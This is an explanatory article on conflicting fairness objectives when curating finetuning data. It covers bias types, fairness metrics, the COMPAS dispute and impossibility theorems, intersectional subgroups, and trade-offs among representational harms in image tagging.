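# Conflicting fairness objectives in one task and how to balance them when curating finetuning data

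## How one task comes to contain several kinds of bias

A machine-learning model that sorts job applications, captions photographs or scores loan applicants can treat people unfairly in more than one way. It may pass over women, misjudge older applicants more often than younger ones, and describe some people in insulting terms. Developers often try to fix these biases by changing the model's training examples. But a change that reduces one bias can increase another, and the developer then has to choose between aims that each seemed reasonable on their own.

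### Pretraining, finetuning and the downstream task

Most developers start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a very large, general collection of images or text. They then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own field, called the finetuning dataset. The job the finetuned model does is the downstream task. For example, an employer might finetune a general language model on past applications, each with the label "shortlisted" or "rejected". A model that assigns labels to new cases is a classifier.

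Bias can enter during pretraining or finetuning. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that image models inherit biases from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the finetuning dataset can correct them one at a time. It is also more practical to intervene during finetuning, because pretraining datasets are so large that few people who use a pretrained model could inspect them, let alone collect them again. The finetuning dataset is small, and the developer usually chooses what goes into it, knowing by then what the model is for and whom it might hurt.

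This control is limited, and for some developers it is shrinking. Customers of a closed commercial model can finetune it only while the vendor allows it. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve finetuning to organisations that had never used it, and it will stop remaining customers from starting new jobs on January 6, 2027. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that the company told developers its newer models follow instructions well enough that prompting is cheaper and faster than finetuning. Google and Amazon still offer finetuning of some commercial models, and developers can finetune openly available models themselves.

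### Four kinds of bias

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and some other feature that holds in the training data but should not be used for predictions. Wang and Russakovsky's example is a classifier that detects bags under the eyes in photographs of faces. If the label is correlated with one gender in the training photographs, the model can base its predictions partly on gender, and it will then wrongly report eye bags more often for one gender.

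Underrepresentation means that the training data contain too few examples of a group, or of one appearance of an object, for the model to do well on it. For example, image classifiers recognise a pump bottle as soap more readily than a bar. The same problem affects photographs of other household objects from poorer countries, because they often look different from the ones in the usual datasets.

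Unequal error rates are a fault in the results, whatever their cause. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial image-analysis programs had trouble classifying the gender of people with dark skin. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) tentatively attributes this to the shortage of dark-skinned faces in popular datasets.

Stereotyped or demeaning output harms people through how it depicts them, even if the model denies no one a job or a loan. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, examined captions that a leading system of the time wrote for 17,360 photographs. Even after the researchers controlled for the size and position of objects, the captions mentioned a tie less often when annotators had labelled the main person as female. They could not be sure that a stereotype explained the gap. The evidence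 of demeaning output was clearer, with 27 captions containing one of four known insults, most often "girl" for a grown woman.

These categories overlap. A shortage of examples often leads to unequal error rates, and a stereotyped caption may come from a spurious correlation. But fixing one problem does not automatically fix the others. Adding photographs of women in ties might correct the omission without changing the use of "girl".

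### A résumé classifier with 100 shortlisted examples

Suppose an employer's finetuning dataset contains 100 résumés with the label "shortlisted". By sex and age they divide like this:

| | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Men | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Women are outnumbered 40 to 60, and so are older people. The correlation level, the share of examples with a given label that belong to one group, is therefore 40% for women and 60% for younger people.

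The totals don't show the worst disparity, which is the shortage of older women. If age and sex were unrelated, we would expect 16 older women among the 100 (40% of 40), but there are 4. Simple prejudice against women or against older people doesn't explain the table, because women outnumber men three to two among younger candidates, while men outnumber women nine to one among older ones.

What a model learns from this also depends on the rejected résumés. If they are evenly divided among the four groups, being an older woman becomes a strong sign of rejection, and the model may rely on this spurious correlation instead of qualifications. Older women are also underrepresented, since the model has only four examples from which to learn what a promising résumé from this group looks like. The table therefore contains two kinds of bias along two sensitive attributes, the characteristics used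 to compare groups.

### Measuring unfairness

To say that a bias has grown or shrunk, one needs a measure. Let Y stand for the truth (1 if an applicant is in fact suitable), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it shortlists the applicant), R for a score between 0 and 1, and A for the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) then reads "the probability of being shortlisted, among members of group a". In this notation, which follows the textbook chapter *Classification* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the common measures are:

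- Base rate: the share of a group for whom the outcome is true, P(Y = 1 | A = a). *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) uses parole as its example: if 65% of people succeed on parole, the base rate for success is 0.65.
- Selection-rate difference: the gap between two groups in the share the model accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- True positive rate: of the suitable members of a group, the share the model accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). The false negative rate is 1 minus this.
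- False positive rate: of the unsuitable members of a group, the share the model accepts anyway, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).
- Calibration: among people with the same score, the outcome occurs equally often in every group and at the rate the score states, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. Of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% should prove suitable, whether they are men or women.

Error-rate parity holds when both the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same for every group. A "positive" is the outcome the model is meant to predict, which may be good or bad for the person. In hiring, a false negative hurts the applicant, but in a model that predicts loan default, a false positive does, because the positive outcome is default.

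A hypothetical example shows how a model can satisfy one of these measures and fail others. 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. The model shortlists 40 suitable and 5 unsuitable men, and 24 suitable and 7 unsuitable women. Both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so error-rate parity holds exactly. Yet the model shortlists 45% of the men and only 31% of the women. Also, 89% of the shortlisted men are suitable, compared with 77% of the shortlisted women, so an employer who learns from experience may come to trust the model's choices of women less.

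When several attributes are involved, researchers usually compare the groups formed by every combination and report the largest gap. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four groups, whose selection rates are 50% (white men), 40% (non-white men), 30% (white women) and 20% (non-white women). The largest gap is 30 percentage points. If the groups are equally large, an auditor would find a gap of only 20 points by looking at sex alone, or 10 by looking at race alone. A group defined by two or more attributes together, such as non-white women or older women, is called an intersectional group. Comparing such groups reveals the larger gap, but *Classification* cautions that the comparison does not by itself capture the distinctive disadvantages their members may face.

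### Four conflicts

People who agree on which groups to compare can still disagree about what to equalise, since each criterion has a known weakness. A company can equalise selection rates by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. More of the women selected will then do badly, which gives them a poor track record. Calibration can also be abused. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. The scores can be perfectly calibrated even as the bank shuts out creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

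The sharpest dispute is over error-rate parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that when groups differ in their true distribution of risk, even a model that judges every individual accurately will have different error rates across groups, and that equalizing those rates often means deliberately misclassifying people. Defenders of the criterion reply that unequal error rates show which groups the mistakes harm most, and that measuring them gives developers a reason to collect better data on those groups.

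An algorithm cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) describes calibration and equal false positive rates as "directly at odds" whenever base rates differ, and theorems establish which combinations of criteria are impossible. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) observes that the choice among criteria often falls to whoever designs the algorithm.

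Correcting bias on one sensitive attribute can worsen it on another, as the résumé table shows. Suppose the employer balances the sexes by reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. Each woman now counts as 1.25 résumés and each man as about 0.83, so that each sex totals 50. Because most of the women are young, this also raises the younger candidates' share from 60% to 65%, which worsens the age imbalance. Correcting age first instead lowers women's share from 40% to 35%. Some weights balance both attributes, but a developer who corrects one attribute at a time will not find them. The résumé numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied 11 methods of improving fairness to one attribute. Fairness on the attribute they had left out fell in 57.5% of cases on average.

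Types of harm can conflict even when only one group is affected. Banning a list of offensive words can keep a captioning system from demeaning people, but it can also remove words that members of a group use to describe themselves. Some of these words, such as "twink", an example from Wang and colleagues, are insults only in certain contexts or from certain speakers. Removing the self-descriptions along with the insults causes erasure, the failure to recognise people or things associated with a group. Demeaning and erasure are both representational harms, meaning harms to a group's standing through how it is depicted, and none of the error rates listed above would measure the trade-off between them.

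The remaining conflict is between fairness and accuracy or plain fact, and how real it is depends on what one means by fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that in American criminal justice, a woman usually poses a lower risk of future violence than a man with a comparable record. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women. Accounting for sex makes the scores more accurate, which conflicts with fairness if fairness means ignoring sex, but makes them fairer if it means not punishing women for risks they do not pose.

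The factual version of the problem occurs in language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, compiled 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which have a correct answer that distinguishes between groups. One asks which group is overrepresented in a given occupation, and another asks whether a baseball cap or a hijab is the headwear that a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid. They then tested three large models from 2024 with four wordings of an instruction to be unbiased. Adding the instruction lowered performance in nearly every case on the questions where the correct answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

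That conflict may be less deep than it looks. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. It therefore has the model first identify any difference that matters and then decide. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this did significantly better than asking in one step, so at least some of the lost accuracy came from how the question was asked. Both studies changed prompts rather than training data, so they don't show whether a well-chosen finetuning dataset would have the same effect.

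### The question as Wang and Russakovsky left it

Wang and Russakovsky raised the problem of balancing such conflicts through finetuning data in the limitations section of their 2023 paper. Each of their experiments targeted a single bias, either a correlation with gender or a shortage of one kind of image. They wrote that real tasks will probably have many relevant biases, which may be "even at odds". They left the question of how to balance these biases when curating a dataset to future work.

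They did not measure such a conflict. They cited the captioning study for support, but its point about word lists is a caution to designers, not an experimental result. It therefore remains unclear how often the biases in one task actually conflict, and what mix of examples a curator should choose when they do. The employer with 100 shortlisted résumés, for example, would have to decide how many more older women to look for and how much to rely on the four already in the file.

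## What can be proved about incompatible fairness criteria

Better data may make the model fairer on several measures at once for the employer with 100 shortlisted résumés. But computer scientists and statisticians have proved that, when groups have different base rates, a model that makes mistakes cannot satisfy certain combinations of fairness measures, whatever data it is trained on. Much of this work began with a dispute about criminal justice in Florida.

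### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for defendants in Broward County with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black people and 23% of white people as high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black people and about 47% of white people as low risk. Both kinds of error therefore worked against black defendants. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) reprints these four rates with two of them swapped. Only the pairing given here fits ProPublica's finding that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants.

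Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. It measured reliability by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive prediction for whom the prediction is true. Other defenders of the program pointed out that its scores were calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) checked these claims on the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The scores were roughly calibrated, and the PPV was about equal for both groups at any high-risk cutoff of 4 or more, but the error rates were unequal at every cutoff.

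Unequal error rates can have serious consequences. Suppose a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence. Chouldechova shows that the average penalty for people who would not have reoffended then differs between the groups by one year times the difference in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, that is about two and a half extra months for black defendants who would not have reoffended.

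### Three conditions on scores

Could a better program have satisfied both sides? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in general it could not. They considered any method that gives people a score between 0 and 1, and three conditions on it:

- Calibration within groups: every score is accurate, on average, for each group.
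- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error-rate parity from yes-or-no decisions to scores. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect, with every score 0 or 1 and correct, or if the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, the model could satisfy all three by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but this wouldn't help the employer distinguish between applicants.

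The proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose that 50% of the men who apply for a job are suitable, and 30% of the women. Let x be the average score of unsuitable people and y the average score of suitable people. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same for men and women. By calibration, the average score of a whole group equals its base rate. Therefore:

Men: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Women: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

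The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions.

The argument doesn't depend on the method of scoring, so it applies equally to a panel of human judges and to a finetuned model, whatever training examples the developer chose.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a small error, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and the smaller the error, the closer to perfect or equal they must be. This version doesn't give the size of the disparity for a realistic model, but the equations above do. A group's shortfall is 1 minus the average score of its suitable people. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, point out that for calibrated scores the shortfall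 equals (1 − p)/p times x, where p is the base rate and x is the average score of unsuitable people. The multiplier (1 − p)/p is 1 for the men and 2.33 for the women. If unsuitable people score 0.2 on average in both groups, the shortfall is 0.2 for men and 0.47 for women. If the model improves until unsuitable people average 0.05, the shortfalls are 0.05 and 0.12. Better prediction reduces the gap between the groups from 0.27 to 0.07 but doesn't eliminate it.

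### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. The proof uses an equation that links four quantities within any group: the base rate p, the PPV, the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

To derive it, count everything as a share of the group. Suitable people make up p, and the model accepts all of them except the share FNR, so the true positives come to p × (1 − FNR). Among the people the model accepts, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of unsuitable people, gives the false positive rate:

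FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives at all. Take a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Suitable | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 350 | 210 |
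| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 150 | 90 |
| Unsuitable | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Shortlisted men and women are equally likely to be suitable, and suitable men and women are equally likely to be shortlisted. But an unsuitable man is more than twice as likely to be shortlisted as an unsuitable woman. To reduce the share of unsuitable men who are shortlisted to 12.9% without missing more suitable men, 84% of shortlisted men would have to be suitable, which would make the PPVs unequal.

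In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With ProPublica's error rates, the identity gives a PPV of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Northpointe's nearly equal PPVs and ProPublica's large disparity in error rates are therefore consistent with each other. The direction of the disparity is also expected given the base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes the error rates of a calibrated score for base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

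*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* instead holds the error rates fixed, at 40% for both men and women on parole. In its invented example, half of each group succeeds at first, and doubling the number of men who fail lowers the men's success rate to a third. Of those predicted to fail, 25% of the men and 40% of the women then succeed. Of those predicted to succeed, 57% of the men and 40% of the women fail. Adjusting the men's predictions can make a prediction of success equally reliable for both sexes, but it lowers the men's false negative rate to 20% while the women's stays at 40%.

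### Which combinations remain possible

Equal selection rates raise the same difficulty. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) groups the older results under three broad notions of fairness: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in every group. When base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy any two of these unless it predicts perfectly. Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate. It is the proportion of suitable people times the true positive rate, plus the proportion of unsuitable people times the false positive rate. If men and women have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if the model accepts suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which is no better than guessing.

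Narrower criteria, which each equalize a single statistic across groups, are easier to combine. Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven such statistics: selection rate, false negative rate, false positive rate, PPV, false omission rate (the share of rejected people who are in fact suitable), accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. When base rates differ, any two of the criteria can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. Seven pairs are not part of any of those five sets, so there are 12 combinations (seven pairs and five sets of three) to which none of the other criteria can be added.

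Some of these combinations are less attractive than they look. The right-hand column of this table comes from working out what each set of three requires when base rates differ.

| Equal across groups | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, false negative rate, false positive rate | The model does no better than guessing |
| False negative rate, false positive rate, accuracy | The two error rates also equal each other |
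| False negative rate, PPV, ratio of errors | Nothing more, since equality on the ratio follows from the other two |
| False positive rate, false omission rate, ratio of errors | Nothing more, for the same reason |
| PPV, false omission rate, accuracy | Acceptances and rejections are right equally often |

The shortlist of 1,000 men and 1,000 women above is an example of the third row. So a developer can often satisfy two criteria, and sometimes a third without further sacrifice, but not both calibration and full error-rate parity.

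Smola and Smola also prove a broader result, that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. If the groups' data differ in any way, the groups will be unequal on some criterion outside the list, even if their base rates are the same. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate based on a checklist, but the result is less worrying than it sounds because the proof counts any statistical difference between the groups as a violation. If men and women list different hobbies on their résumés, that difference violates some criterion, but few people would call it unfair.

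### Relaxing the conditions

Pleiss and colleagues found that a model that must stay calibrated can satisfy only one error-rate constraint, which can be equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or an equal weighted sum of the two. They use average scores in place of the usual rates. To satisfy the constraint, the developer randomly chooses some members of the group that the model serves better and replaces their scores with the group's base rate.

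If the men's shortfall is 0.2 and the women's is 0.12, replacing the scores of about one woman in seven, chosen at random, with 0.3 raises the women's shortfall to 0.2 and keeps their scores calibrated. The other disparity remains, because unsuitable men still score 0.2 on average and unsuitable women 0.09. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method can do better if the original scores are the best available. They still found the solution unsatisfying because few doctors or judges would accept withholding information about people at random, and they suggest that it may be wiser to choose one goal.

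The theorems rule out having both calibration and error-rate parity for a single output, but many systems produce both a score and a decision made by comparing that score with a cutoff. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration of the scores and error-rate parity of the decisions. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the decisions already have error-rate parity. Suppose every shortlisted man gets a score of 0.89, every shortlisted woman 0.77, every rejected man 0.18 and every rejected woman 0.09. The scores are calibrated because they match the true share of suitable people in each of these four sets. A cutoff of 0.5 for everybody reproduces the original decisions, so the error rates remain equal.

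This works only if, in every group, the PPV is at least as high as the cutoff and the share of rejected people who are suitable is below it. The example would fail with a cutoff of 0.8, because only 77% of the shortlisted women are suitable. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54, and removed the racial disparity in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. But the method requires some randomisation of scores, and the PPVs remain unequal, so Northpointe's criterion is not met.

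Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, say the theorems are often misread as showing that calibrated scores rule out equal error rates. They also reject the balance conditions as a requirement on scores, because a model can violate these conditions even if it gives every person their exact true risk, much as Corbett-Davies and Goel argued against error-rate parity. They would instead compare how well the scores separate positives from negatives within each group, which is compatible with calibration.

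A different reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. A developer who knows the base rates and has set a tolerance can then work out, before training, whether a suitable model could exist. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, the PPVs are 12 points apart. If the false positive rate for women falls from 10% to 5%, their PPV rises to 87%, and the groups are within five points of each other on all three measures. On five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found large sets of models that met such tolerances. They also found that meeting them can be easier when there are fewer places to fill.

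That is consistent with the approximate theorem, because the model in this example is right about more than 80% of people. For the weaker model in the table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, allowing a small difference in error rates is not enough to equalize PPV. If the men's rates stay the same and the women's error rates may differ from theirs by up to five points, the women's PPV can reach only 56%, compared with 70% for the men.

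It also matters whether the tolerance is measured as a difference or a ratio. False positive rates of 10% and 5% are only five points apart, but one is twice the other, and ProPublica objected to a ratio of nearly two. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios, which remain informative when errors are rare. A developer should therefore check both measures before calling a gap small.

Another option is to train a model to compromise between the criteria. Gultchin and colleagues penalise the larger of two violations, that of error-rate parity or that of equal predictive values, so that the model cannot reduce one by letting the other grow unchecked. They compared this with a method that targets only the true positive rate, averaging over 40 runs on COMPAS data. Their method gave a similar gap in true positive rates (9 points, compared with 10), a smaller gap in false positive rates (3.7 points,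 compared with 5.4) and a slightly larger gap in PPV (12 points, compared with 11). They also used the penalty to finetune a model already trained for accuracy, which cut the larger violation by about 40% on the training and validation data. These gains are useful, but they come from changing the training objective, and the experiments did not test whether a choice of examples could achieve the same.

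### Whether fairness requires every criterion

A conflict between two criteria is a moral dilemma only if both matter in the case at hand. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that calibration across groups matters only in some cases. They use a philosophical account of discrimination as treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that tends to leave the group's members worse off. In their recommendation system example, uncalibrated scores lead one group to expect worse results than the other, which is discrimination. In another example, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores, but the lack of calibration wrongs nobody because error rates are equal and neither group is worse off.

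Philosophers have also disputed error-rate parity. Loi and Heitz are persuaded by a thought experiment that others have used to show that fairness cannot require it in every possible situation. The opposing argument is that unequal error rates are unfair when they imply that wrongly punishing a member of one group matters less than wrongly punishing a member of another. These positions are compatible, since error-rate parity can be important in some cases without being required in all of them.

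A model's purpose can therefore settle some conflicts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment, where the law may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Purpose alone doesn't settle the conflict in hiring, because suitable applicants have a claim to equal chances and an employer who sees the scores needs them to mean the same thing for everyone, so someone still has to decide which claim is stronger.

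### Fair on each attribute, unfair on their combinations

So far the comparisons have involved two groups. With two sensitive attributes, a model can look perfectly fair on each and be as unfair as possible on their combination. Suppose that equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men apply, and the model decides like this:

| | Younger | Older | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
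| Women | Accepts all | Accepts none | 50% |
| Men | Accepts none | Accepts all | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

An auditor who compares women with men, or younger with older applicants, finds no disparity, yet older women are never selected. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave a similar example with race and gender in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and named the problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. Comparing error rates by sex or age can miss the same pattern. If half of each of the four groups is suitable, the true and false positive rates in the table are also 50% for each sex and each age group.

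This conflict is avoidable, unlike the one between calibration and error-rate parity. A model can have the same rate for all four groups, and if it does, its rates for women and men are also equal. This is because the rate for women is an average of the rates for younger and older women, and the same is true for men.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes. Ordinary learning methods can still find violations in practice, and the researchers used them to train reasonably accurate models on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. It also doesn't make sense to protect every conceivable group, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

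The impossibility theorems are also more likely to apply when groups are defined by two attributes, such as sex and age. The base rate for women is an average over younger and older women, and likewise for men, so the base rates of the four combined groups differ by at least as much as those of the two sexes, and often by more. If men and women have the same base rate but younger and older women do not, the exception for equal base rates applies to the comparison of the sexes but not to the comparison of all four groups.

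### What the proofs imply for choosing data

A curator cannot change the base rates among the people the model will later judge, but can influence which criterion the model violates, and by how much. For instance, adding examples of suitable women may lead the model to accept more women. That would lower women's false negative rate and raise their false positive rate, which may suit some purposes but not others.

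Resampling changes the base rates in the training set but not in the real applicant pool. Suppose the employer duplicates the résumés of suitable women until half the women in the dataset are suitable, as half the men already are. A model that learns these data well will be calibrated for applicants of whom half the women are suitable, when the real figure is 30%. By Bayes' rule, a woman with a score of 0.7 then has only a 50% chance of being suitable, while a man with the same score has a 70% chance.

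The false positive rate is calculated only from unsuitable people and the false negative rate only from suitable people, so changing the proportion of suitable people doesn't necessarily change either rate. Error-rate parity on a resampled dataset can therefore carry over to real applicants, provided that the suitable and unsuitable people in the dataset resemble those who apply. Calibration and PPV generally don't carry over, so a model may satisfy several criteria on resampled data but fail some of them in use.

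There is evidence of such false reassurance in hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The result appeared to reach parity by the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

A curator still need not accept the recorded base rates as true. The label "shortlisted" records an employer's past decision, and if that employer overlooked good older women, the dataset understates how many are suitable. Better labels would correct the estimate, and the conflict might be smaller than it seemed. Duplicating résumés cannot establish this, because the curator chooses the base rate it produces.

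Base rates can also change in the world itself. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who adapt their behaviour to the rule used to judge them, as applicants might by taking a course that employers reward. It proves that a rule can then achieve both error-rate parity and equal PPVs, even between groups who face quite different costs. This result concerns the design of rules and incentives, and a finetuning dataset can contribute only through the decisions the model later makes.

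The most promising thing a curator can do is to collect more informative data about each person. Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the theorem, and the calculations above show the disparity shrinking as a model approaches it. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar tested the value of information on an American household survey, predicting who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and bills two years later. They compared people with at most a secondary education to people with more, and measured what share of the creditworthy in each group would get a loan:

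| Method | More education | Less education | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information, most accurate model | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All information, calibrated with equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive information left out, most accurate model | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Leaving out the sensitive information made creditworthy people in both groups less likely to get a loan, cost the lender more, and left a gap of more than eight points. Keeping it allowed the lender to close the gap at a small cost, though the false positive rates still differed, at 30% and 34%. Smola and Smola prove an extreme version of this: when base rates differ, features that contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also contain no information about the outcome. Partial removal is possible, but the further apart the base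 rates are, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive power. Collecting a work sample from every applicant would therefore probably ease the employer's conflict more than deleting every clue to an applicant's sex.

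## When preventing one harm causes another

The theorems concern predictions that turn out true or false, such as whether an applicant is suitable. When a model describes photographs, however, no base rate determines whether a caption should mention that someone is a woman, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which caption does harm. Better prediction doesn't resolve such disagreements, so a curator who removes one harm from a finetuning dataset may introduce another.

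### Four harms in image tagging

Image tagging means attaching words to a photograph to describe what is most important in it. Search engines and photo libraries use the tags to find images, and other programs turn them into descriptions for blind people. Because people read the tags, argue Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, the tags affect how people see social groups. They distinguish four representational harms:

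- Reifying: treating a group as natural and fixed, when its boundaries are social and disputed. A system that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" assumes that there are only two genders and that both are visible.
- Stereotyping: repeating over-generalised beliefs about a group, for example by tagging female doctors "nurse". Correct tags can do this too, if they mostly give men's professions and women's looks.
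- Demeaning: suggesting that a group deserves less respect. Google Photos notoriously tagged a photograph of Black people "gorillas". Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" is a milder case.
- Erasing: failing to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity. A system may have a tag for the Bible but none for the Quran, or may tag a march of women suffragists "people", "walking" and "street".

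They raise a separate concern about individuals. A system that assigns people an identity without their consent denies them the ability to identify themselves. This can lead to any of the four group harms and can also expose people to violence or job loss.

The usual measures of fairness don't distinguish between these harms. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing tests into five kinds, such as comparing accuracy between groups or altering part of an image to see whether the tags change, and found that each kind could detect all four harms. Even high accuracy can indicate a problem. If a system's gender tags appear to be perfect, that is a sign of reifying, because nobody can read gender perfectly from appearance. An auditor who checked only for equal error rates would find nothing wrong with the same system.

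### Choosing labels, filtering images and balancing tags

A curator who worries about reifying social groups can delete every label that names one, which may also protect people from surveillance. But the model can then no longer tag suffragists in a photograph as women, so its tags omit the reason they were marching. One compromise would be to keep group labels only where the people in the photograph supplied them. The training data would then respect self-identification, but the finetuned model would still have to guess from appearance when it tagged new photographs.

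Labels for clothes, objects and practices raise a similar problem. Suppose a model tags a towel wrapped around someone's head as a "turban", which trivialises a religious garment. Deleting the label prevents the mistake, but it also removes the correct tag from photographs of Sikhs wearing turbans. The curator could instead add correctly labelled photographs of both turbans and towels.

Filtering out whole images can also erase groups from the training data. Pornographic images that demean women are an obvious candidate for removal, but finding them usually requires another classifier, which may flag harmless photographs of a group as well. For example, when the blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.

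If a model describes Black and white football players differently, the remaining option is for the curator to make the distribution of tags the same for both groups. This reduces stereotypes, but Katzman and colleagues point out that it can also deny that belonging to a group has shaped people's lives. For example, a curator who equalised the tag "protest" across racial groups might discard photographs of civil rights marches.

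Better data would help with some of these conflicts. More examples of turbans would reduce both the insult and the omission, and a more accurate filter would remove fewer innocent images. But even with a perfect tagger, developers would still have to decide whether to name people's groups, and whether to tag groups equally when their experiences are unequal. Katzman and colleagues argue from examples, so they don't establish how often any of these conflicts occurs.

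### How the intended use changes the priorities

Katzman and colleagues argue that a system's purpose can settle some of these questions, as it can with the choice between statistical criteria. Developers of a tagger for a social media platform might remove certain tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning anyone. Developers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasing groups is worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag. The difference makes sense because blind people, unlike sighted people, can't see what the tags leave out.

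A system's purpose doesn't determine whose interests come first, however. A blind user may want a full description, while the person in the photograph may not want a machine to announce their race or gender. Even a safeguard that seems uncontroversial can create such a conflict. In their captioning study, Wang and colleagues suggest making a system more cautious about mentioning animals when people are in the picture, to help prevent errors like labeling people "gorillas", but this would presumably also make the system leave out some guide dogs.

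Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, propose a compromise in which captions mention gender only when it is clearly visible. They compare a model's internal representations of 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ mainly in gender, and find the directions in which each pair differs. For a new photograph, they remove the component along these directions if it is weak and keep it if it is strong. In their example, the caption for a skateboarder changes from "a young man" to "a person", while a woman on the phone stays "a woman". This prevents guesses based on weak evidence, but it still assumes that strong visual cues reveal gender, the assumption that Katzman and colleagues call reifying.

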